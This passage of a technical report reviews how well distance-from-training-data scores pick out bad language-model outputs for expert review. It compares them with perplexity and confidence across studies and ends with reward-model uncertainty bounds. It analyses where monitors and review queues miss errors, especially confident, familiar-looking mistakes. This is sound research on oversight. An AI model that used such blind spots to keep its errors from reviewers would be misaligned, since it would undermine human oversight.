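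The correlation was larger within some sources, however, at 0.177 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.214 for Reddit and 0.314 for chats. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as repetitive or irrelevant ones, look very different from human-written ones. Output distance would then be informative where the model often produces such summaries. On BBC articles, the model probably makes subtler mistakes, such as a wrong detail in a well-formed sentence. Input distance did much worse, with correlations between −0.033 and 0.133 within the four sources.

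The same pattern appears in a second experiment, on English-to-French translation. The table uses the input score, which worked better for that task. Quality is the average score from BLEURT, an automatic measure that tracks human judgements of translation. The last column shows the rank correlation between novelty and poor quality within each collection.

| Text | AUROC for recognising it | Quality | Correlation within it |
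|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.389 | 0.781 | 0.197 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.091 |
| Held-back text like the training data | (the comparison) | 0.674 | 0.147 |
| Medicine | 0.840 | 0.643 | 0.013 |
| Information technology | 0.959 | 0.588 | −0.060 |
| Reddit comments | 0.943 | 0.565 | 0.083 |
| Subtitles | 0.969 | 0.552 | 0.098 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 | −0.071 |

The result on legal text is a detection failure, and the output score did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.355. Ren and colleagues found that the legal collection shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test collection did, which may be why it looked familiar. But the model also translated it better than anything else, so a reviewer looking for bad translations would have been right to skip it. The news from 2014 shows the opposite problem, because the score could usually tell it apart from the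 held-back text even though its translations were better on average.

### Combining novelty with perplexity

Perplexity had its highest correlation with poor ratings, 0.256, on BBC articles, where distance had its lowest. On chats, perplexity's correlation fell to 0.068. Ren and colleagues explain this by saying that perplexity reflects uncertainty from ambiguity in the task, such as an article with several reasonable summaries, while distance reflects uncertainty from a lack of relevant training data.

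They combined the scores in two ways. The simpler one converts each score to a percentile and adds the two, so a summary at the 90th percentile for perplexity and the 40th for distance gets 130. The other uses a tenth of the data to fit a linear regression that predicts an automatic quality score.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
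| Sum of percentiles | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |

The sum of percentiles uses no quality labels and did almost as well as the regression, so novelty must account for nearly all of this gain. Outside the mixture, combining perplexity and output distance helped only on CNN and the Daily Mail, where their correlations were 0.186 and 0.177 separately but 0.350 together. That result comes from 100 summaries and needs repeating before anyone relies on it. On BBC articles, adding distance to perplexity made the result very slightly worse.

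A team that chose its score by detection AUROC would have picked the worse predictor of quality. A classifier trained to tell reference embeddings from background embeddings raised the detection AUROC on CNN and the Daily Mail from 0.958 to 0.989, but its correlation with poor ratings over the four sources was only 0.213. It gave similarly high scores to unfamiliar news and to chats, although the chat summaries were far worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance gave the unfamiliar news intermediate scores.

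Which score is best also depends on how many outputs people can review. On translations, distance beat perplexity only when the team discarded more than about 65 per cent of the outputs. The health service's experts can read 2 per cent, and perplexity was better at that end of the ranking. On summaries, distance was better at almost every discard rate.

### Measuring distance from correct answers

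These distances worked poorly when later researchers applied them to larger, general-purpose language models. Vashurin and colleagues found in their LM-Polygraph benchmark that the distances were much worse than trivial baselines at picking out bad outputs. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. They tested two newer models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Gemma 2 with nine billion, on summarising and several kinds of question answering.

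Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, is based on the average quality of the outputs that remain as those with the highest scores are discarded first. It is the improvement over discarding at random, divided by the improvement that perfect knowledge of quality would bring. A perfect score gets 1, a score no better than random gets 0, and one that discards the good outputs first gets a negative number. On most datasets, distances computed from one averaged embedding per answer had ratios close to 0 or negative. They gave a meaningful signal only on school mathematics problems, and even there the probability that the model assigned to its own answer did better.

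Vazhentsev and colleagues changed both the representation and the reference set. They have the model answer a set of training questions, then grade the answers by exact match where possible and otherwise with AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another. They keep only the answers that pass and, at every layer of the model, fit a mean and a covariance to the individual token embeddings from those answers. For a new answer, they compute each token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens, which gives one number per layer. They then reduce these numbers to ten and fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from them, using graded answers that they held out when fitting the means and covariances.

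The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio for Llama with the relative version of the distance. "Both" means that the regression also receives the answer's probability. In the last column, which covers only some datasets, the researchers trained the method on every dataset except the one in that row.

| Task | Probability of the answer | Regression on distances | Both | Both, trained on other tasks |
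|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 | |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 | |
| Chat summaries | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Questions that invite false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Science reading questions (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | |
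| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

These results are much better than those from Ren's distance within BBC news. Each row covers a single dataset, so they don't come from separating good sources from bad ones. But the method uses correctness labels in two places, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from novelty.

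Token distances predicted quality less well when they were fitted to all the training answers instead of only the good ones. On MedQUAD and TruthfulQA the difference was 0.2 to 0.3, as large as many of the scores in the table. To use the better version, a team needs verdicts on which training answers are good.

The regression again uses labels. It learns which layers matter for a particular task, and it doesn't have to link greater distance to lower quality. If wrong answers to some kind of question lie unusually close to the mean at one layer, the regression can learn to treat closeness at that layer as a sign of error. It is therefore better described as an error classifier that takes distances as inputs.

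Still, the distances seem to be good inputs. SAPLMA, an earlier method, also uses correctness labels, but trains a small neural network on the model's embeddings. The regression on distances beat it in 13 of 16 comparisons using Llama. The test isn't clean, because SAPLMA had embeddings from one layer and the distances came from all of them, but it does show that labels alone don't guarantee a good result.

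The combined method depends on relevant labels, so it is less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where reviewers would most want help finding errors. When trained on other tasks, it scored below the answer's probability alone on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, though it stayed well ahead on MMLU. SAPLMA fell from 0.481 to −0.097 on MMLU. The most robust version was a hybrid that blends the ranking from the regression with the ranking from probability. It stayed ahead of probability alone on MMLU (0.770) and SciQ (0.644), and scored almost the same as probability alone on MedQUAD (0.355) and TruthfulQA (0.283).

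The method looks practical for a team that already collects verdicts on one stable task. On most datasets, it did nearly as well with 200 to 500 graded answers as with several thousand. The calculation added 5 to 8 per cent to the model's running time, while methods that sample several answers to each question added at least 315 per cent.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored individual claims within longer answers, using a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The regression on distances detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.647. Claim-conditioned probability, which measures whether the model's other candidate words would have changed the claim's meaning, reached 0.716, and a hybrid of the two reached 0.750. Adding distance again improved a better signal when the method was trained on labels.

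### Forty-six scores on four kinds of error

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 46 scores. A hallucination here is a statement unsupported by the evidence the model should have relied on. In one of their four tasks, the evidence is a supplied document, and human annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Two more tasks ask for short and long factual answers that Wikipedia should support. The last asks about something that doesn't exist, and the right response is to say so.

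The table shows the AUROC for finding bad responses, averaged across three models. Robust density estimation compresses the embeddings, then computes a Mahalanobis distance in a way that limits the influence of outliers.

| Score | Supplied document | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
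| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity with Mahalanobis distance | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The three distances never do meaningfully better than chance, and on two of the tasks they do far worse. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response needn't look unusual, because it comes from the same model as a sound one. That would explain an AUROC of 0.5 but not one of 0.27, which means that the bad responses looked more familiar than the good ones.

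The reference sets are one likely reason. Agnimo and colleagues fitted the distances to each task's training examples and describe no step that kept only the correct responses. In every combination of task and model, more than half of the responses they evaluated were bad. Mistral, for example, accepted the false premise in 94 per cent of the questions about nonexistent things. If the reference responses were similar, a correct refusal would differ from most of them and get a high novelty score. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance for Mistral on that task was 0.26. This explanation also fits the large improvement that Vazhentsev and colleagues got from keeping only good answers.

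Length probably contributes on the task with supplied documents. The larger Llama model hallucinated in 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85 per cent of the longest fifth. Averaged embeddings tend to make long responses look familiar, so the responses most likely to contain an unsupported statement would get the lowest novelty scores. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.69, higher than any of the distance scores.

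The fifth row also gives reason to distrust the two ordinary distances in this study. It averages the percentile ranks of perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance, yet it matches perplexity alone to two decimal places on all four tasks. Adding a score that ranks many responses backwards should have changed the results. It would not change them if almost every new response were farther from the mean than all the reference responses, because the distance would then contribute the same top percentile every time. This can easily happen when the reference set is too small to estimate a covariance matrix. Each set had about 1,000 examples, while the two smaller models use embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Ren's translation experiment had 100,000 examples for embeddings of 512 numbers. Robust density estimation should be less affected because it reduces the number of dimensions first, but it also failed,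 so a shortage of data is probably not the only cause.

The studies also used old models. Agnimo and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and versions of Llama 2 with seven and 13 billion parameters, all released in 2023, because the human annotations cover responses from those models. Vazhentsev and colleagues used somewhat newer models, but none above nine billion parameters. Current systems make fewer of these mistakes, and these studies don't show whether the mistakes that remain look more or less familiar.

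### Rare facts in ordinary sentences

These results seem to conflict with good evidence that models are less accurate on facts that appear rarely in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in a trivia collection. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. Retraining a smaller model without relevant documents also lowered its accuracy on the affected questions, which suggests that the missing documents cause the errors.

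Two newer tests had similar results. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, the three models failed to object to nonexistent things in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. These things are an extreme case of unfamiliarity, since no training document can describe them. Metzger's index, which rises with rare wording in the Pali source, was also better than random reading at finding major errors. So unfamiliar questions produce more errors, at least when "unfamiliar" means that the training data contain little about the subject.

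An embedding may barely reflect how little training data a model had on a topic. Suppose one patient asks the health service for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and another asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug for a disease that affects 500 people. The questions have the same form and general subject, so their embeddings could easily be close together, even though the training data may have included a million documents about paracetamol and three about the other drug.

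The answers may be even more alike than the questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that when a question goes beyond what a model knows, its answer tends to resemble the responses it was fine-tuned to give to unfamiliar questions. If those responses were confident and specific, the model will probably give a confident, specific dose for the rare drug. Because that answer will be worded like thousands of correct ones, its distance from them will be small. The service could instead count how often each drug's name appears in a large public collection of text and send answers about the rarest drugs to its experts.

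## Harmless novelty and familiar errors in the queue

Even when unfamiliar outputs are wrong more often than familiar ones, most errors can still be in familiar outputs, because most outputs are familiar. Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are unfamiliar and 9,500 are familiar. If 12 per cent of the unfamiliar outputs and 4 per cent of the familiar ones are wrong, there are 60 errors in unfamiliar outputs and 380 in familiar ones.

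| | Outputs | Wrong | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| Familiar | 9,500 | 380 | 9,120 |

Reviewers who read all 500 unfamiliar outputs find 60 errors, compared with about 22 in a random 500. But they never see the other 380 errors, which are 86 per cent of the total. The unfamiliar outputs would contain half of the errors only if 76 per cent of those outputs were wrong.

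Metzger's Pali translations show a milder version of this. Major errors were far more common in the fifth of the translations with the most novel sources, but slightly more than half of all major errors were in the other four-fifths.

No real detector picks out exactly the 500 unfamiliar outputs. One that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of familiar outputs would do well on most benchmarks. Here it would flag 475 unfamiliar outputs and 475 familiar ones, because familiar outputs are 19 times as common. If the familiar outputs it flags are no more likely to contain errors than other familiar outputs, the queue of 950 contains 76 errors, or 8 per cent, with 57 in the unfamiliar outputs and 19 in the familiar ones. A random 950 would contain about 42.

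### The break-even point

Let e_u and e_f be the error rates of unfamiliar and familiar outputs. Let π be the share of all outputs that are unfamiliar, and q the share of the queue that is. The queue's error rate is q·e_u + (1 − q)·e_f, and a random sample's is the same with π in place of q. The difference between them is

(q − π)(e_u − e_f)

Any detector better than chance makes q larger than π, so the queue finds more errors than random reading whenever e_u is larger than e_f. In the example, the difference is 0.45 × 0.08, or 3.6 percentage points (8 per cent versus 4.4 per cent).

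The detector's accuracy changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so below the break-even point a better detector makes the review less productive. Suppose only 2 per cent of the unfamiliar outputs are wrong. Reading all 500 then finds 10 errors, while a random 500 contains about 20. The imperfect detector's queue has an error rate of 3 per cent, higher than the 2 per cent from perfect detection, because half of the outputs in it are familiar.

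A reviewer who reads only unfamiliar cases can find fewer mistakes than one who reads at random. For example, the film-review classifier that Arora and colleagues tested was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar business reviews than on film reviews.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If s_u and s_f are the average harm from an unfamiliar and a familiar error, the queue prevents more harm than random reading when

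e_u·s_u > e_f·s_f

If the error rate is 2 per cent in novelty review and 4 per cent in random reading, novelty review is worthwhile only if unfamiliar errors are more than twice as harmful as familiar ones. If the rates are 12 and 4 per cent, random reading is better if familiar errors are more than three times as harmful as unfamiliar ones. The health service might reasonably give a high weight to wrong doses of rare drugs, but it should choose the weights before seeing which ranking comes out ahead.

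Reading time also matters. If an expert needs 15 minutes for an unfamiliar answer and five for a familiar one, error rates of 12 and 4 per cent both yield 0.48 errors found an hour, so the threefold difference in error rate no longer gives novel outputs an advantage. Teams can measure all of these quantities only if they also read some familiar outputs, because a queue of novel outputs provides no estimate of e_f.

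### Errors that look familiar

Some errors are familiar because people often make them. The TruthfulQA benchmark consists of questions that tend to elicit myths and misconceptions. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because their training data contain the company's advertising slogan, but no razor is objectively best. *CHORD* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a hallucination detector, notes that a fluent and common answer may be the false one. Because the benchmark is public, current models may have learned the right answers to many of its questions, but a myth within a narrow profession could persist longer.

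A correct answer can even look more unusual than the myth it corrects. A truthful model asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon has to say no, and a reference set made up mostly of plain assertions may contain few denials. Such differences in wording can also distort tests of error detection. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove them from truthfulness benchmarks, partly by having a language model write false answers that contain negations and a hedge, so that a detector can't succeed just by picking out answers that sound like rebuttals.

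Other errors are familiar because the model repeats them. Suppose it misreads "twice weekly" as "twice daily", and 300 of the 380 familiar errors are copies of this mistake. A method that looks for outliers within the day's outputs will rank all 300 low, because each has 299 close neighbours, but a random sample of 100 outputs has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

The reference set can also contain the error. Suppose the approved answers include 40 that give a dose from an old guideline and none that give the new dose. With k = 10, an answer that repeats the old dose has plenty of close neighbours, and one with the new dose may have none. The correct answer then gets the higher novelty score, so experts review it instead of the wrong one. Adding more approved answers won't help if they come from the old guideline too.

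### Looking for confident mistakes

Before large language models, researchers met a similar problem in systems that asked people to check only uncertain predictions. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a system that predicts whether a photograph shows a cat and asks a person to check only the low-confidence predictions. Nobody checks the high-confidence predictions, so any mistakes among them go through. Researchers call these mistakes unknown unknowns.

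In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had people search for these mistakes directly. Participants submitted examples they expected a model to get wrong, and earned more for larger failures. Because they used their own ideas about where a model might be weak, they could find mistakes that neither low confidence nor distance would flag for review.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated more of the search. They illustrate the problem with a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white or brown cats. It can separate these examples by colour alone, so it confidently labels a white dog a cat. If the embedding recorded only colour, a form of feature collapse, the white dog would sit close to the white cats and a distance score would miss it too.

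Their method groups predictions with similar features and similar confidence. It then samples from every group and returns more often to those where a person has found mistakes, while still trying groups it has sampled little. Finding a mistake earned a reward of 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.2 for checking. For text, the penalty rose with length. The team could check a fifth of the confident predictions.

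The comparison included two novelty rankings. One chose the examples farthest from their nearest training example (nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1), and the other used average distance from the training data. Both earned less than the guided search on all four datasets, even though only they had access to the training data. Three of the datasets were text, represented by the words each passage contained, and the fourth was photographs of cats and dogs.

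Not all of those mistakes were familiar errors in the strict sense. In three of the datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues had removed whole subgroups, such as the white dogs, from the training data, and a richer embedding might have marked some of these as new. Removing subgroups also makes mistakes more likely to cluster, which suits their method. The experiment is still good evidence that when mistakes cluster, reviewers' earlier findings can be a better guide than distance.

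### Detecting failures and detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most direct comparisons of failure detection with OOD detection come from image classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that the stated purpose of many OOD papers is to detect wrong predictions, but their experiments test whether a score identifies out-of-distribution images. That test penalizes a detector for flagging a familiar image even if the classifier got it wrong.

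One proposal is to measure errors among the predictions that a system accepts. A program ranks the predictions from most to least trusted, accepts a growing share of them, and averages the error rate over all shares. With four predictions, one of them wrong, ranking the wrong one last gives error rates of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, for an average of 0.06. Ranking it first gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, for an average of 0.52.

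The table shows this average, as a percentage, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Confidence is the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Familiar classes, corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Unseen types within familiar classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
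| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Distance scores did worse than confidence scores on familiar images in all six collections that Jaeger and colleagues tested. They helped mainly when the images belonged to new classes, and the test for new classes excluded familiar images the classifier had misclassified. No method beat plain confidence scores across all the tests.

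Rounding can make confidence look less useful than it is. Computers often store confidence scores with too few digits, so many round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC for finding the vision transformer's mistakes from 0.949 to 0.859. A team comparing distance with confidence should check for such ties first.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that scores designed for OOD detection were worse than confidence at separating right from wrong predictions on familiar images. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, confidence had an AUROC of 0.849. The energy score, which combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes, had 0.768, and ODIN had 0.690. All three scores ranked the same predictions, so only the order differed. The OOD scores also did worse than confidence on ImageNet. The results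 for energy and ODIN agree with those for Mahalanobis distance, although neither is a distance score.

Zhu and colleagues explain this by deriving the best possible rule for each task. To avoid wrong labels, a system should reject an input x when the probability of its most likely label is too low:

max P(y | x) < 1 − c

where c is the cost of a rejection relative to a mistake. To avoid foreign inputs, it should reject x when

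p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) ≤ (1 − π_in) / π_in

where π_in is the share of inputs that are familiar. The first rule depends on whether the classes are hard to tell apart at x, and the second on whether familiar inputs are rare there.

Ranking by density and ranking by confidence can prioritize very different inputs for review, even in one dimension. Suppose familiar inputs come from two equally common classes, normally distributed with means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. These inputs are densest at 0, where even the best classifier is wrong half the time. At 4, they are about 109 times rarer, but the best classifier is wrong on only about three in 10,000 of them. A reviewer choosing between these two points would check 4 first if looking for low density, but 0 first if looking for low confidence. If an input at 4 comes from a third class, however, the classifier is certain to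 be wrong despite its high confidence.

Text has cases like the point at 0. The health service may have thousands of answers that recommend an adult dose and thousands that recommend a child's dose. A question about a small 13-year-old could fall between the two groups. Every phrase would be familiar, but the model may well choose the wrong dose.

### Using two scores

If distance and confidence find different errors, a team can use both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this with image classifiers by accepting a prediction only if the input looked familiar enough and the classifier was confident enough. They counted an accepted prediction as an error if it was wrong or if the image was out-of-distribution. The table shows the average percentage of accepted predictions that were errors.

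| Familiar collection and unfamiliar images | Confidence | Nearest-neighbour distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 20.3 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 36.8 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 24.1 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 9.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 |

The reduction from adding distance to confidence was larger for far-OOD images on both collections. But some improvement was inevitable, because the measure uses the correct labels to select the best pair of thresholds, and one available pair is always equivalent to using confidence alone.

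Li, Sha and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they chose the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, and then tested them on handwritten digits. They used F1, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each method accepted correct predictions. F1 was 24.4 per cent with confidence alone, 24.9 with an OOD score alone and 26.0 with both. The gain is small and comes from one experiment, but it is a fairer guide to what a team could expect.

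Neither score helps much with mistakes that are both confident and familiar-looking, as widespread misconceptions probably are. *Confidently Wrong* reports more success with classifiers that use a model's internal state, but training them requires labelled errors.

### False alarms that are real errors

The queue arithmetic assumed that a detector's false alarms were no more likely to be wrong than other familiar outputs. That may be too pessimistic for image classifiers. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, used CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and compared four detectors on foreign images. They measured the false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection separately against familiar images that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The rate was 11 to 37 per cent against the correctly classified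 images and 39 to 85 per cent against the misclassified ones, so the detectors often confused foreign images with familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

This is consistent with the results from Zhu and colleagues. ODIN's AUROC of 0.690 is worse than the 0.849 for confidence, but it still means that, by ODIN's score, a randomly chosen misclassified image looked more foreign than a randomly chosen correct one 69% of the time. An OOD score can contain useful information about errors and still be a poor choice when a better score is available.

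*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scores monitors both on OOD detection and on their effect on the system. Flagging a familiar image is always a false alarm for OOD detection, but for the system it counts as a success if the classifier got the image wrong, because the alarm cancels a mistake, and as a failure if the classifier was right. Across 79 datasets, the three monitors tested were no more accurate overall than a random one, so false alarms that catch errors don't guarantee a useful monitor.

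The effect on a review queue could be large. Suppose the detector in the opening example still flags 475 familiar outputs, but is four times as likely to flag a wrong familiar output as a correct one. About 68 of the 475 are then wrong, instead of 19. The queue of 950 contains 125 errors, or 13 per cent, and the flagged familiar outputs are wrong slightly more often than the unfamiliar ones.

The break-even point also changes. If only 2 per cent of unfamiliar outputs are wrong, reviewing this queue still finds about 77 errors, compared with 37 in a random sample of the same size. Whether the queue beats random review depends on the error rate among all the outputs the detector flags, including its false alarms. A benchmark that reports only how well a detector recognises unfamiliar inputs doesn't include this rate.

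For language models, the effect may be reversed. Most of the detectors that LeVine and colleagues discuss use a classifier's outputs, and an unfamiliar image and a confusing familiar one can both produce low confidence. A distance between text embeddings is not so directly linked to the model's uncertainty. In the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, bad responses often had lower novelty scores than good ones. If that also holds among familiar outputs, the ones a detector flags will contain fewer errors than a random sample of familiar outputs. A team can check by comparing the error rate among the familiar outputs its detector flagged with the rate among those it didn't.

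## Why distance should predict reward-model error, and when the argument fails

Distance from the training data has been a weak guide to which answers are wrong, but it is more likely to predict where reward models err. For a simple kind of reward model, there is a proof that errors stay small near the training data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed that an AI agent could defer to a person when its reward model was uncertain, for instance on inputs unlike the training data. It also warned that the uncertainty estimates of the time were not good enough for this.

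### A bound for a linear final layer

Suppose the last layer of the reward model is linear, so the reward is r(z) = wᵀz. Here z is the embedding of a prompt and response, and researchers call its m coordinates features. Each training label compares two responses, and it depends only on the gap between their rewards, wᵀx, where x is the difference between the two embeddings. The labels therefore carry information only about directions in which the compared responses differed. The matrix

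V = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

records how much they differed in each direction, summed over all the training pairs.

The easiest case is one in which people report the reward gap itself as a number, with independent random errors of standard deviation s. Least squares then gives an estimate ŵ whose error has covariance s²V⁻¹. For a new pair with difference d, the error in the predicted gap is (ŵ − w)ᵀd, and its standard deviation is

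s √(dᵀV⁻¹d)

The square root is the width of the comparison. It has the form of a Mahalanobis distance, but measured from a difference of zero instead of from a mean. V is also a sum instead of an average, so the width shrinks as labels accumulate, and quadrupling the number of comparisons of the same kinds halves it.

Real labels usually show only which response won. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound for this case. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits the error into two factors:

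|(ŵ − w)ᵀd| ≤ √((ŵ − w)ᵀV(ŵ − w)) × √(dᵀV⁻¹d)

The first factor doesn't depend on the new pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most about

C √(m + log(1/δ)) / γ

where C is a fixed number. The error on a new pair is therefore at most a constant times its width. If the training pairs never differ in some direction, V has no inverse, so Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. This adds a term to the bound that depends on how large the true weights could be.

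The number γ comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two responses' rewards into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. If reward gaps can be as large as G, then γ = 1 / (2 + e^G + e^−G). The bound is multiplied by 1/γ, which is about 5 when G is 1, 22 when G is 3 and 150 when G is 5. This factor grows so fast because, when people nearly always prefer the same response, their choices give little information about the size of the gap. Under the model, people choose the better response 99.3 per cent of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8 per cent at a gap of 6, and telling those rates apart takes a great many labels.

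*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) works out the constant for rewards between 0 and 1, where the slope of the curve is at least 1/(2e) (0.18). Its lemma multiplies the squared error by 2e (about 5), but the slope should also be squared, which raises the factor to about 30. Either constant is too loose for the width to serve as an error bar, so the width is more useful for ranking comparisons.

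A finer calculation weights each training pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. An evenly matched pair gets a weight of 0.25, and a pair at 99 per cent gets about 0.01. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, gives this weighted version but drops the weights in its experiments because they change whenever the model does. If every training pair is evenly matched, the standard error of a predicted gap is roughly twice the width.

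### What the proof assumes

Zhu and colleagues assume that the true reward is linear in the features, so some set of weights would reproduce what people want exactly. They also assume that the features are fixed before training on the labels begins. Labels must be independent, and each must favour a response with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the true reward gap, so that labellers' mistakes average out. A team that chose later pairs based on earlier labels would need a different proof, probably with a larger constant.

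Even when all of this holds, the width limits how large the error is likely to be but does not determine its actual size. If two comparisons have independent, normally distributed errors and one width is twice the other, the comparison with the smaller width will still have the larger error about 30 per cent of the time. With a tenfold difference, this happens about 6 per cent of the time.

### Novel responses and novel comparisons

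The bound applies to the difference between two responses, which can be familiar even when both responses are novel. Suppose the health service's reward model has two features, how clear an answer is and how strongly it urges the patient to see a doctor. The training data contain 100 comparisons between answers that differ by one unit in clarity only, and one comparison between answers that differ by one unit in urging only. Then V = diag(100, 1), and the width is √(d₁²/100 + d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in clarity and urging between the two responses.

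| Responses | Width of each alone | Difference | Width of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 1) and b = (0, 1) | About 1.0 and 1.0 | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| c = (0, 0.5) and e = (0, −0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1.0 |

Responses a and b are both far from the data because they urge the patient strongly, and a single label provides little information about how strong urging affects the reward. But they urge equally strongly, so this uncertainty cancels when the model compares them. They differ only in clarity, and the model has learned the value of clarity from 100 labels, so it can rank them reliably unless their true rewards are nearly equal.

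Responses c and e look half as novel as a and b, but the model's uncertainty about how they compare is ten times as large, because they differ only in the direction with a single label. A team that sent the most novel responses to its experts would choose a and b, but it would learn more from c and e. One more comparison like c and e cuts the width from 1.0 to 0.71, while one more like a and b cuts it from 0.1 to 0.0995. Zhu and colleagues likewise suggest asking people about pairs whose feature difference is poorly covered.

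The paper's example is a more extreme version of a and b. The two responses share a feature that no comparison has tested, so the width of either response alone can be arbitrarily large while the width of the comparison stays below 1. The paper handles this by subtracting a reference vector from every embedding, and suggests using the most common vector in the data. Some reference is necessary because the labels determine only reward gaps, so the error on a single response has no meaning until someone chooses what to compare it with. For a reviewer who ranks single answers, a sensible baseline might be the answer that an earlier version of the model gave to the same question.

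Several practical methods measure uncertainty for each response separately. *RewardUQ* computes an interval for each response's reward, then combines the ends of these intervals to bound the preference between two responses. In the example, this gives the comparison of a and b a width of about 2.0 instead of 0.1. Ensembles, which train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty, have a related problem. If one model scores every response 10 points higher than another, their disagreement can look large even when they agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem by training each model to keep its scores centred near zero.

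Ignoring differences between paired responses can also make a model look too certain. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) sum their matrix over single responses. Suppose the training data consist of 100 pairs like a and b. Every response urges the patient equally strongly, so no label shows whether urging is good. But a matrix summed over the 200 responses counts that feature 200 times and gives the difference (0, 1) a width of only 0.1. The true error on that difference could be almost anything, so a bound based on this matrix can hold only if its constant is very large. When Zhang and colleagues train a policy, they do use differences, because they subtract the rewards of reference responses.

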